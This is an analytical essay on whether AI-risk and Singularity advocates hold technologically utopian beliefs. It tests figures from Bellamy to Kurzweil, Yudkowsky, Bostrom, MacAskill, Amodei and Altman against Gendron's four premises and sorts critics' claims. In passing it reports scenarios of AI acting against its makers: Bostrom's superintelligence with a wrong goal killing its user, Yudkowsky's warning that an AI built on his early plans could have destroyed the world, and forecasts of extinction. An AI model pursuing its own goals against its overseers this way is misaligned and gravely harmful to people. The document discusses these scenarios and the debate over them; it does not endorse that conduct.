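# The Charge of Technological Utopianism Against AI Risk and Singularity Advocates

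## What is technological utopianism, and who is accused of it?

Technological utopianism is the belief that advancing technology can and should bring about an ideal or near-ideal society. Historians use the term for novels, tracts and political programmes going back to the nineteenth century. Critics now also apply it to people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to transform the world, including many who warn that AI could cause human extinction. Calling this last group utopian seems odd at first. Whether the word fits depends on what the earlier utopians believed and what the accused expect AI to do.

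### The belief and its history

In *Technological Utopianism in American Culture* (1985), the American historian Howard Segal studied twenty-five writers active between 1883 and 1933. Each published at least one work that praised technology as the means to an ideal society and gave a blueprint for that society. They ranged from obscure amateurs to Robert Thurston, the first president of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The best known was Edward Bellamy, whose novel *Looking Backward* inspired hundreds of socialist clubs and a national political party.

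These writers were trying to predict the future accurately and did not think of themselves as dreamers. The future they described looked much like the America they lived in, with much more of what it already had. They worried about crowding, disease, selfishness and a general sense that people had lost control of their lives, and they used the ideal future to criticise the present and suggest improvements. They were more practical and less revolutionary than European utopians. According to a notice in *Technology Review*, Segal concluded that American society had since built the outward parts of their utopias in places, but had not encouraged the selflessness and social cohesion meant to accompany them.

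The belief also spread beyond America. The Bolsheviks imagined a country of magnificent factories and mechanised farms that would supply everything people needed. In the 1990s many people in the internet business expected computers to free the individual from big government and bring permanent prosperity, until the dot-com crash. Scepticism has an equally long history. In 1843 Henry David Thoreau reviewed John Adolphus Etzler's vision of a mechanical paradise and found it too optimistic, too materialistic and authoritarian.

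Bernard Gendron, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, reduced the modern form of the belief to four premises in 1977:

1. A technological revolution is under way, and it is carrying society into a post-industrial age.
2. In that age technological growth will at least keep going.
3. This growth will put an end to economic scarcity.
4. The end of scarcity will put an end to every major social evil.

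Each premise builds on the one before, and a person can accept the earlier ones and reject the next. Someone may accept that a revolution is under way and expect it to peter out, as earlier ones did. Someone else may expect growth without limit and still deny that it ends scarcity, since people's wants grow too, and some goods (a house with a view of the sea, a seat in parliament) stay scarce however much factories produce. The claim that plenty would end every major social evil also needs a theory about people, because it is plausible only if crime, war and oppression come from want. Someone who thinks that cruelty and the wish to dominate have other sources will reject it, even for a world in which nobody lacks anything.

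That last step makes the view utopian. Without it, Gendron's premises are a forecast of great wealth, which may be wrong but is not a vision of an ideal society. Testing the charge against a particular author therefore means looking for this belief, or something close to it, in their writing.

### Two weaker beliefs

People often confuse technological utopianism with the belief that technology is powerful. Someone can hold that belief and expect either good or bad outcomes. A person who thinks AI could kill everyone credits it with at least as much power as a person who thinks it will cure every disease.

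Another related view is that technology is on balance good. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism*, analyses it as the stance that technology plays a key role in making the good prevail over the bad. His example is Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who answered a question about climate change by saying that people can invent their way out of any box. For Danaher, the good prevails only if there is more good than bad, so a small improvement to a mostly bad world is not enough. If the only change were that everyone got an extra ice cream each week, nobody in such a world would have a reason for optimism. But the bad does not have to disappear, and a world that still has wars and illnesses can meet his standard.

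Danaher also distinguishes optimists by how confident they are. Some hold that the good must prevail, some that it probably will, and some only that it could, given hard work and some luck. An optimist may even think that things are good now but that we are at serious risk of losing what is good. He concludes that the strong forms of techno-optimism are indefensible, but that a modest form based on what people choose to do may survive criticism.

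Suppose three people all accept a forecast that AI will cure most diseases within twenty years. The first adds that the same knowledge will let a small group engineer a plague. This person has expressed only a belief in the power of technology. The second is an optimist, who thinks the cures will outweigh the new dangers. The third is a utopian, who goes further and says that people freed from disease and want will have nothing serious left to fight about.

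### Good's argument and the Singularity

Most of the expectations that attract the charge go back to a short argument by the British mathematician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

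Good thought that the explosion would follow "unquestionably" once the machine existed, but that conclusion needs two assumptions he left out. One is that intelligence is what limits the design of better machines, when the limit might be experiments, materials or factories. The other is that if each improvement makes the next one harder to find, the gain in intelligence is enough to make up for it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides the process into three feedback loops, in which AI could improve AI software, improve chip technology, and speed up chip production. Forethought's researchers expect automation to reach software first, where the delays are shortest because they come from training new models, and chip production last, because somebody has to build the plants. An explosion might need only better software, or it might also need better chips, or both better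 chips and more chip factories.

Good's own text expresses both hope and alarm. Its opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", sounds utopian. In an earlier piece, Good (1962) had imagined medicine advancing greatly every month while human scientists played a lesser role. But he was less sure when he estimated the machine's value in 1965. He started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested a million times as much for the machine, a "megakeynes", "although the sign is uncertain". The machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but it might also make humanity redundant. By the distinctions above, Good was certain of the machine's power but unsure whether its effects would be good.

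The word "Singularity" came later, from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, and refers to a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes very fast or unpredictable. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge quoted Good's argument and wrote that, for him, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he wrote, there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

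People have used the word "singularity" to mean different things. In a 2007 post published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted these meanings into three schools, each with a modest claim and a strong one.

The school of accelerating change holds that technological advances speed up later ones, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In its strong form, it holds that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which allow fairly precise forecasts of when a given invention will arrive. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil is its best-known advocate. According to the glossary of LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, he dates the Singularity to 2045.

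Vinge's school is called the event horizon school, after the boundary around a black hole that nobody outside can see past. On this view, human brains have produced all progress so far, so once something smarter takes over, the future will be stranger than most science fiction. In the strong version, nobody can predict that future at all, just as you cannot know where a chess computer will move unless you play as well as it does.

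The remaining school, to which Yudkowsky assigned Good and himself, is the intelligence explosion. Its strong claim is about how fast intelligence would improve. Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, progress accelerates until it reaches physical limits, though not necessarily along a smooth curve.

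Yudkowsky observed that the modest versions of the three claims support one another, while the strong versions tend to conflict. A forecaster who extends today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts Vinge, who held that no such forecast is possible. The forecaster also contradicts Good's chain reaction, in which progress would outpace the old trend. So evidence against Kurzweil's dates is not by itself evidence against Good's argument. None of the three claims includes the premise that social evils will end. Yudkowsky also complained about a fourth meaning, which he thought newspaper readers had made up, in which the Singularity is some vague huge event that "crazy nerds" believe in as a religion.

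### Two definitions of existential risk

The technical term for this fear is "existential risk", and its definition matters because it contains an idea of what a good future would be. In *Existential Risks*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined it as a risk "where an adverse outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" (humanity and whatever may succeed it) "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". One of his examples is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, whose makers gave it the wrong goal. It is told to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked.

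The definition does not specify what the potential is for. In the classification that follows it, Bostrom specified "posthumanity". He called extinction in a sudden disaster a "bang". He used "crunch" for an outcome in which human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, and he counted this as an existential disaster too.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reworded the definition. An existential risk is now one that "threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, failing that, "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Technological maturity does not appear in this sentence. It enters through the four classes into which he then divides such risks:

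- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches it.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches it in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches it with good prospects, and later developments ruin them for good.

He defines technological maturity as "capabilities affording a level of economic productivity and control over nature" that comes "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". A mature civilisation could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build artificial minds that have experiences.

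Humanity might settle at roughly today's level of technology, live in peace and comfort for hundreds of millions of years, and end when the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. Bostrom's one-sentence definition from 2002 leaves open whether this is a catastrophe. His 2013 classes count it as permanent stagnation, and he says the classes other than extinction are "of comparable seriousness" to it. He argues that the loss would be enormous because mature technology could support astronomical numbers of very long and fulfilling lives. His 2002 category of "crunch" already covered much the same case.

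But maturity is not enough for a good outcome. Bostrom's example of a flawed realization is a rich and capable civilisation of machines that lack consciousness, so nobody is there to enjoy the wealth. He also writes that humanity may not yet know what its best ends are, and that the shortest path to maturity may not be the best one. Critics have attacked him for using maturity as the standard at all.

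### The people accused

Discussions of the charge often mention three movements. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits, such as ageing. Bostrom reflects this view when he says that permanently preventing any such change in human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, or in its strong form the overriding one. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and part of it works to reduce existential risk. A person can belong to any of these movements without belonging to the others; many effective altruists, for example, give money to fight malaria.

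The charge lumps together four groups with very different views on policy. Optimists like Kurzweil want AI research to continue because they expect people to merge with intelligent machines and escape illness and ageing. Risk advocates, who argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, want developers to slow down or stop until someone can show how to control such systems. Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible, without government interference. The heads of the leading AI companies mostly want their own firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, with safeguards they consider adequate.

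The groups share some ancestry, which makes it easier to understand why critics lump them together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations of risk advocates, was once called the Singularity Institute. Even under that name, it declined to predict whether an intelligence explosion would go well or badly. Its stated aim was to make the consequences good, and it said that trying to intervene would be pointless if the outcome were already settled.

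## Who has made the charge, and what does it claim?

Critics have grouped these advocates together since at least 2000, when the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, published a long attack on the beliefs of his colleagues. Much of it was about software, which he thought was far too unreliable to bring about a Singularity. Recent critics are more likely to write about the power of billionaires, and some of them have little in common with Lanier beyond criticizing the same groups.

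### Bad software and bad extrapolation

Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, listed six beliefs that make up what he called "cybernetic totalism". Five concern philosophy and science, including the beliefs that people are no more than patterns of information and that Darwin's theory is the best account of all creativity and culture. The remaining belief is that computers will soon master matter and life, perhaps around 2020, after which being human will be either impossible or very different. Lanier called this an eschatology, the theological term for a doctrine about the end of the world. He discussed Kurzweil, who looked forward to this change, together with the programmer Bill Joy, who accepted Kurzweil's forecast but dreaded it.

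Lanier's main objection to the forecast was that hardware was improving exponentially and software was not. Ten years earlier, his laptop had indexed his files in about an hour, but his new one, though faster in every way, needed all night. Doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work, and large programs fill up with old code that causes trouble whenever somebody changes it. Some of his colleagues hoped that fast computers would evolve better software by themselves. Lanier replied that in every known case, whatever can change fast cannot change very much. He gave the example of germs, which soon adapt to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

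This argument also depends on a forecast. Lanier expected no superintelligent engineers because he assumed software would improve as slowly over the next fifty years as it had over the last fifty. Kurzweil extended a fast trend instead, but neither trend had to continue.

Lanier himself expected huge and sudden changes from technology. He feared that the very rich would buy something close to immortality and become almost a separate species. Kurzweil, the manifesto's best-known target, did not hold every belief on its list. In his reply, Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he agreed with at least one of the six objections, the one against people who dismiss subjective experience.

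In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special issue on the Singularity. Most of the articles said it would happen, according to *IEEE Special Report On the Singularity*, a reader's note on the website Slashdot by jbcarr83 (2008). The science journalist John Horgan, one of the sceptics, wrote that engineers and scientists should help with the world's problems instead of indulging in "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies", a line he repeats in *The Singularity Cult* (2025).

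Another sceptic, the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann, doubted that technology was accelerating at all. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he compared his own life with his grandmother's. She was born in the 1880s and lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent in her lifetime. He was born in 1956 and thought the inventions of his own lifetime had made far less difference.

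He added that even a real acceleration might not continue. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute from the brain to a computer, and four years later they could send 40. Enthusiasts extended the trend and concluded that this kind of communication would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann answered that sending the bits takes great concentration, which makes it far more tedious than talking. To remove that limit, scientists would have to know much more about how thoughts correspond to processes in the brain, and no one can predict from the trend when they will.

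The comparison of two lifetimes is weaker, because it depends on which inventions one counts. A commenter on the article, TomC, gave a long list of changes since about 1957. He also wrote that a history of acceleration is only supporting evidence, and that the real question is whether anyone can build an AI that improves itself. This seems right. Nordmann's evidence counts against Kurzweil's smooth curves but does little to weaken Good's argument.

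### When "if" becomes "when"

Nordmann's most useful objection comes from a paper on human enhancement and nanotechnology that he had published a year earlier. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes a habit of beginning a sentence with something that might become possible and ending it with a consequence that demands attention now, as though the possibility were sure to happen.

One of Nordmann's examples concerns ageing. If doctors could stop people from ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. But some people treat anyone who questions the research today as complicit in murder, although nobody has shown that the research will work. Nordmann called this "foreshortening the conditional". He contrasted it with the statement that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if global warming continues. People who hear that statement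 keep their attention on the "if" by asking whether the warming will continue and whether they can stop it.

He criticised both opponents and supporters of enhancement for devoting scarce moral attention to an imagined future. *Against nanoethics*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, argues that early ethical debate also makes a technology look inevitable before anyone has properly tested how likely it is.

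Nordmann's objection works against some arguments about AI but not others. It works against someone who says that we must prepare for superintelligence because it would be dangerous, since this skips the question of whether superintelligence will arrive. It doesn't work against someone who says that superintelligence has a one in twenty chance of arriving within twenty years, and that a chance of this size justifies some preparation. This person treats superintelligence as uncertain, just as people insure a house against a fire that will probably never happen. Nordmann could still question the basis for the one in twenty estimate.

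### Gods and politics

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the main problem was political. In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, Carrico (2007) argued that "superlative" writing about technology turns three attributes that theologians give to God (omniscience, omnipotence and perfect goodness) into superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance.

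In his view, each of these inflates something ordinary and worth having. He paired superintelligence with well-founded knowledge, superlongevity with health care that people freely consent to, and superabundance with shared wealth. People get the ordinary goods by working and arguing with one another. Someone who expects a technology to deliver the inflated versions has less reason to take part in politics, and may prefer to join what Carrico called a "Robot Cult". He wrote that his criticism was ultimately not about technology. In a later article in the journal *Existenz*, he called the superlative hopes faith-based and pseudo-scientific, and replaced superlongevity with "supercapacitation" in his list.

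The parallel with God is loose, since living for a very long time is not much like being able to do anything. Nor is a likeness between two ideas evidence of how capable machines will become. Superabundance is the most relevant of the three, because Gendron's technological utopian also expects plenty to end social evils. Carrico's political objection applies to people who expect technology to make politics unnecessary, but not to someone who campaigns for laws to control AI because they expect it to become very powerful.

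### Becker's book and its reviewers

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, makes the fullest recent version of the charge in *More Everything Forever* (2025). In a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews, he attributes "the ideology of technological salvation" to many venture capitalists, executives and other "thought leaders" of the technology industry. He says this ideology reduces complicated problems to technical ones, suits an industry that needs perpetual growth, and promises an escape from all limits, including those of ordinary morality.

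Becker's book begins with Yudkowsky, a risk advocate, rather than a billionaire. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) notes that Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity include perfect health, immortality and something at least as good as mansions with robotic servants for everyone. Becker also argues that many of the plans cannot work. He considers a self-sustaining civilisation on Mars effectively impossible because the radiation is too high, the gravity is too low, there is no air and the soil is poisonous.

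Most reviewers liked the book. Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* says the book argues that this vision is "implausible and morally fraught". Truthdig's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* praises Becker for exposing "fever dreams". Karpf, in *Book Review*, calls the book "a serious treatment of unserious ideas" and says he would assign it to students but would not make them read the accelerationists themselves. Students who read only Becker could not check whether he describes the accelerationists fairly. *The Atlantic*'s review, extracted in Book Marks' *More Everything Forever*, is also favourable, but the reviewer thinks many technologists are less blinkered than Becker sometimes suggests. A commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *More Everything Forever*, calls the book a familiar leftist critique.

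In the most hostile review, *The penalty of Adams*, the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) accuses Becker of contradicting himself. He writes that Becker calls superintelligent AI an impossible fantasy but also wants heavy regulation to stop companies from building it. But these positions conflict only if Becker wants the regulation to prevent superintelligence itself. Companies that chase an impossible goal can still use a lot of energy and gain a lot of political power, and a government might want to limit both.

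Ćirković also disputes Becker's claim that people would do better to stay on Earth even if a giant asteroid were about to hit it, because everyone on a Martian base would die without supplies. Ćirković replies that only the first phase of a settlement would depend on Earth. His reply addresses the asteroid example, but not Becker's physical reasons for doubting that a settlement could ever become independent.

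Horgan wrote about the subject again in October 2025 and praised Becker highly. In 2008 he was, in his words, the "token skeptic" at the Singularity Summit in San Jose, where he debated Kurzweil and treated the whole thing as a joke. He says he now takes it seriously because of ChatGPT, which surprised him, and because of Donald Trump. He writes that some of the world's richest men believe in a version of the Singularity and have grown close to Trump, who has cut regulation of AI.

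Horgan describes a clip in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says that climate change will not be very hard to address "once we have a really powerful superintelligence". Horgan objects that the data centres behind AI are making climate change worse today. That harm must be weighed against the benefit Altman hopes for, but it does not show that the benefit will not come. Nordmann's objection addresses the problem more directly, because Altman says "once", as if superintelligence were certain to arrive, when he has only justified saying "if".

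### Critics with little in common

People from several camps now make some part of the charge. In AI ethics, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies that they say drive the race to AGI. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* criticizes writers on the left for persuading themselves that AI is something to hate, mock and ignore. One of its examples is the podcast host Will Menaker, who responded to a discussion of advanced AI by asking what would happen if China developed time travel first.

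In the humanities, Ruby Thelot argues in an essay for the Social Science Research Council that the AI apocalypse is no different from earlier prophecies of the end of the world. On this view, the warnings express old anxieties and matter less for policy. That conclusion does not follow from the resemblance, since epidemics have happened even though frightened people have also imagined many plagues.

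Working scientists tend to attack the forecasts. By September 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport was answering employees of the AI company Anthropic, several of whom had just said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport replied that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can create superintelligent AI. His "fairy tale" ends terribly, so he is accusing the employees of believing something false rather than of expecting an ideal society.

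Some critics want AI to advance faster. The accelerationist investor Marc Andreessen has called AI risk a cult, though Becker attacks him too. The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, write more calmly. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say their critics tell them their work will destroy the world, and they answer that no evidence could ever count against such a story. Andreessen and Becker can therefore both speak of a false religion, even though Andreessen wants fewer limits on AI companies and Becker wants more.

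### The four claims

These critics agree on a target more than on an accusation. The publisher's description of Becker's book gets most of the charge into one sentence. It says that Silicon Valley's obsessions, including the one with escaping death, are "heartless, baseless, and foolish" and are really about "oligarchic power". That is at least four separate claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

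- Predictions: the forecasts are false or baseless. The evidence is the record of past forecasts and the quality of the arguments for new ones.
- Values: the future these people want is bad, or they give it too much weight against people alive now. This is a moral question, and a correct forecast would not settle it.
- Motives: they believe what they do because they fear death or want a substitute for religion. The evidence would have to come from how they formed their beliefs.
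- Interests: the beliefs serve companies and rich investors. Here one has to follow the money, as Salon (2024) does when it lists 13 billion dollars from Microsoft for OpenAI and 4 billion from Amazon for Anthropic.

Critics often move from one claim to another within a paragraph. Near the end of his book, in a passage that Ćirković quotes with some gaps, Becker writes about what technology cannot do. Shortened, his sentences make these claims:

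| Sentence | Claim |
|---|---|
| Scarcity and a lack of technology do not cause most of humanity's greatest problems. | Predictions |
| They are social problems and need social solutions. | Predictions |
| More energy, technology or "intelligence" probably will not solve them. | Predictions |
| "Technology can't heal the world." | Predictions |
| "We have to do that ourselves." | Values |

Almost all of this passage is about what would work, and it contradicts Gendron's premise that the end of scarcity will end social evils. A reader could accept every line and still think Becker's opponents are sincere and unselfish. On the same page, though, Becker refers to "the leaders of Silicon Valley and their kept futurists", which is a claim about interests. A reader who has agreed so far may accept that claim too, although nothing in the passage supports it.

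Horgan covers more ground in a passage of similar length:

| Sentence | Claim |
|---|---|
| He stands by his 2008 line about "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies". | Values, motives and predictions |
| ChatGPT shows what "automated-plagiarism algorithms" can do with vast databases, which is impressive. | None (a grudging concession) |
| There have been no breakthroughs against cancer and mental illness since 2008. | Predictions |
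| The mind-body problem is still unsolved. | Predictions |
| Science's limits are as evident as ever. | Predictions |
| Kurzweil, at 77, still insists that science is about to conquer death. | Predictions |
| His yearning for immortality would be endearing if he and his fellows were less arrogant, influential and politically connected. | Motives, and perhaps interests |
| The Singularity "cult" raises the old question of the point of life. | Motives, if "cult" is meant seriously |
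| Its answer is that life is a battle and the point is to win. | Values |
| Warlords, predatory capitalists and Trump see life the same way. | Values |

The sentence about cancer is the easiest to check, and it counts against anyone who promised a cure by now. But it is irrelevant to whether Kurzweil fears death or thinks life is a battle. Those claims need evidence from what he has said and done, and the only such evidence in the passage is his yearning for immortality.

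Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A man who is terrified of dying may predict a cure for ageing and be right. A company can profit from a true warning, as makers of smoke alarms do. Ćirković points out that Becker, who writes about "kept futurists", had a grant from a foundation himself. If the grant does not make Becker wrong about Mars, then the futurists' funding does not make them wrong about AI. Motives and money are a reason to trust someone less when we have to take their word for something, but they matter much less when that person gives an argument we can check.

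In 2000, Lanier asked readers to judge his case against the belief in a coming cataclysm separately from his other five objections, even though he thought the belief followed almost inevitably from the philosophy he disliked. Someone who thinks a mind is nothing but information can still agree with him that software is too brittle for a Singularity.

Two of the claims can conflict. Horgan complains that effective altruism and longtermism put trillions of possible future people ahead of those alive today, and also that effective altruism gives greedy men "intellectual cover". A billionaire who uses concern for future people only as cover does not put them first, so the first complaint does not apply to him. The two complaints could be true of different people, so a critic has to say who is sincere and who is not. Ethan Zuckerman, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Two warring visions AI*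 (2024), thinks that both risk advocates and accelerationists "sincerely believe" their proposals could affect the future of countless people.

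## Do people who warn of catastrophe hold utopian beliefs?

Someone can sincerely believe in a proposal without being a utopian. Whether risk advocates are utopians depends on what they expect and what they hope for. Gendron's four premises (a technological revolution, continuing growth, an end to scarcity and, as a result, an end to every major social evil) help distinguish expecting great change from expecting an ideal society.

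These premises are forecasts, but the general definition of technological utopianism doesn't require one. A person can meet it by thinking that technology could and should bring about an ideal society, while still expecting a disaster. Several leading risk advocates hold roughly this view, and much of the dispute over the word "utopian" is about whether it is enough to make someone a utopian.

### Kurzweil and Yudkowsky

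Kurzweil looks like the easiest person to call utopian, but he also warned of serious dangers. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he calculated that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the pace of its first years. He predicted that molecular-scale machines would make almost any product from cheap raw materials and that people would live as long as they liked. In the first chapter, however, he described the Singularity as "neither utopian nor dystopian" and warned that it would also make people better at acting on their destructive impulses. A later chapter deals with engineered viruses, self-copying machines that could destroy living things, and hostile AI.

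Kurzweil's denial is weak evidence on its own, because Segal's utopians did not think of themselves as dreamers either. In the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he fills a chapter with graphs of falling poverty and violence and rising literacy, and argues that life is getting exponentially better. That comes close to saying that technology cures social evils. But he expects the evils to shrink, which is a weaker claim than Gendron's, and the book also has a chapter on perils. He is a very confident optimist in Danaher's sense, but he does not quite assert the last premise.

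Yudkowsky was seventeen when he wrote "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, which opens with a calculation in which computer speeds become infinite. If speeds double every two years because researchers work on them for two years, then AIs that take over the research will double their own speed after two years. They will then think twice as fast, so the next doubling will take one year, the next six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), so speed would become infinite four years after the AIs take over. The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought and that nothing except thought is needed.

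Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky lists what he has had enough of, including crack houses, dictatorships, torture chambers, disease, old age and world hunger. He writes, "None of this is necessary," and "We can end this." Dictatorship and torture are not shortages of goods, so he reaches Gendron's full conclusion, but for a different reason. Gendron's utopian thinks people do evil because they lack things, whereas Yudkowsky thought that there were "only problems that are hard to a certain level of intelligence", and that people's sole responsibility was to create something smarter than themselves, which could deal with the rest.

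In 2008 he published a series of posts about how he came to reject this. As a teenager he had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it. If so, nobody needed to worry about controlling an AI, and the only urgent task was to build one quickly. He later decided that intelligence is the ability to reach goals, whatever they are, so a machine could be brilliant at reaching a goal that is worthless to everyone else. He concluded that an AI built on his old plans might have destroyed the world.

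Yudkowsky still believed that superintelligence could do almost anything and gave up only the belief that it would be benevolent, so the change was smaller than it looks. Without that second belief, the future he had expected to be paradise is probably a catastrophe. This is why critics find the late warnings similar to the early essay, although their forecasts are opposite.

He also kept thinking about a good future. In his January 2009 essay "Eutopia is Scary", he argued that a society much better than ours would frighten a visitor from our time, as ours would shock Benjamin Franklin, and that utopias which only please their authors are probably badly imagined. The hopes for immortality that Becker quotes against him are also part of his writing about a good future.

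In his latest book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would kill every person on Earth. They want an international treaty to stop the work. In September 2026, after an Anthropic employee had resigned over the dangers of the company's work, Soares told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that everyone dying is "the most likely outcome". This forecast is about as far from Gendron's as possible, although the phrase about current techniques leaves room for someone to build a superintelligence in another way later, with good results.

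### Bostrom and MacAskill

Bostrom has written more openly about paradise than any other risk advocate. His "Letter from Utopia" (2008) is written in the voice of the reader's future self, who describes a happiness beyond anything the reader has known and asks the reader to work towards three changes: protection from death, greater powers of thought and greater well-being. The letter is an appeal rather than a prediction, and its writer signs as a *possible* future self because he will exist only if people succeed.

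*Deep Utopia* (2024) is more useful for testing the last premise. Bostrom asks what people would do with their lives if technology could do everything for them. He supposes that humanity has reached technological maturity and, separately, that it has solved coordination problems such as war and harmful competition. If he believed that plenty removes these evils, he would not need the second supposition. He also points out that some goods would stay scarce, such as being admired more than one's neighbours. So he rejects Gendron's last premise. But he does think that such a world is possible and worth aiming for, so he fits the general definition.

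In a 2026 working paper on when to develop superintelligence, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for ageing, a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest calculation, a person has about 40 more years to live without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, if it stops ageing. Someone who cares only about the expected length of their life should then accept any chance of death below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. Delay can still be worthwhile if it makes superintelligence safer, and Bostrom recommends moving fast towards superintelligence and then pausing briefly before using it fully.

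This result depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only ten years to a life, the acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/50, or 20 per cent. Hope can therefore affect a risk advocate's advice. Bostrom takes the danger as seriously as he did in 2002, but his high estimate of the benefit now makes him more willing to accept the risk.

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, takes a different view. In "No Easy Eutopia", a 2025 essay published by Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a future many people would call a utopia, with great wealth and freedom and none of the obvious evils, might still fall far short of the best that humanity could achieve. Their reason is that a single moral mistake can remove most of a future's value. People in a comfortable society may keep slaves or factory farms and see nothing wrong with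 it. A future society could make a similar mistake in how it treats digital minds, on a far larger scale.

The essay directly denies that plenty brings a near-ideal society. But it is still ambitious, since its two writers measure every future against the best one possible. They are less utopian than Bellamy about what technology will bring, but more utopian about what people should aim for.

### The heads of AI companies

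In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten years. He hopes it will defeat most infectious diseases and cancers and perhaps double the human lifespan. He is less sure that AI will reduce poverty, because corruption and weak institutions can stop poor countries from using technology that already exists. He sees "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace", and thinks democracies would have to secure that result themselves.

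In January 2026 Amodei followed this with an essay on the dangers, "The Adolescence of Technology", which covers AI systems that act against their makers, biological weapons, lasting dictatorships and mass unemployment. On 12 September he called on the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (Czech for "There is a chance of human extinction, says a former researcher at big AI laboratories"). Amodei's forecast for medicine is as bold as Kurzweil's, but his political views are not utopian in Gendron's sense.

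Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity" (2025) is closer to the old style. It says that the takeoff has started and that intelligence and energy will become extremely abundant in the 2030s. With both "(and good governance)", Altman writes, "we can theoretically have anything else". Good governance is the hardest of these conditions, and he says little about how to achieve it. He differs here from Gendron's utopian, who expects abundance itself to produce a good society. Altman admits that whole classes of jobs will disappear, and expects the new wealth to pay for policies that would be impossible today.

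| Author | A revolution is under way | Growth continues | Scarcity ends | Social evils end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | Yes: 20,000 years of progress in a century | Yes, ever faster | Nearly: almost any product from cheap materials | No: they shrink, and new dangers appear |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Yes: AIs will soon speed up their own research | Yes, up to infinite speed | Yes: world hunger is unnecessary | Yes, but through intelligence instead of plenty |
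| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Yes: companies may build superintelligence | Not for people | No: everyone dies | No: everyone dies |
| Bostrom, 2008 and 2024 | Supposed, for the sake of argument | Supposed, up to maturity | Mostly: admiration stays scarce | Not through plenty: solved coordination is a separate supposition |
| Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025 | Supposed | Supposed | Supposed | No: one moral mistake can spoil a rich society |
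| Amodei, 2024 and 2026 | Yes: up to a century of biology in ten years | Yes | Partly: institutions may hold poor countries back | No: AI does not favour peace |
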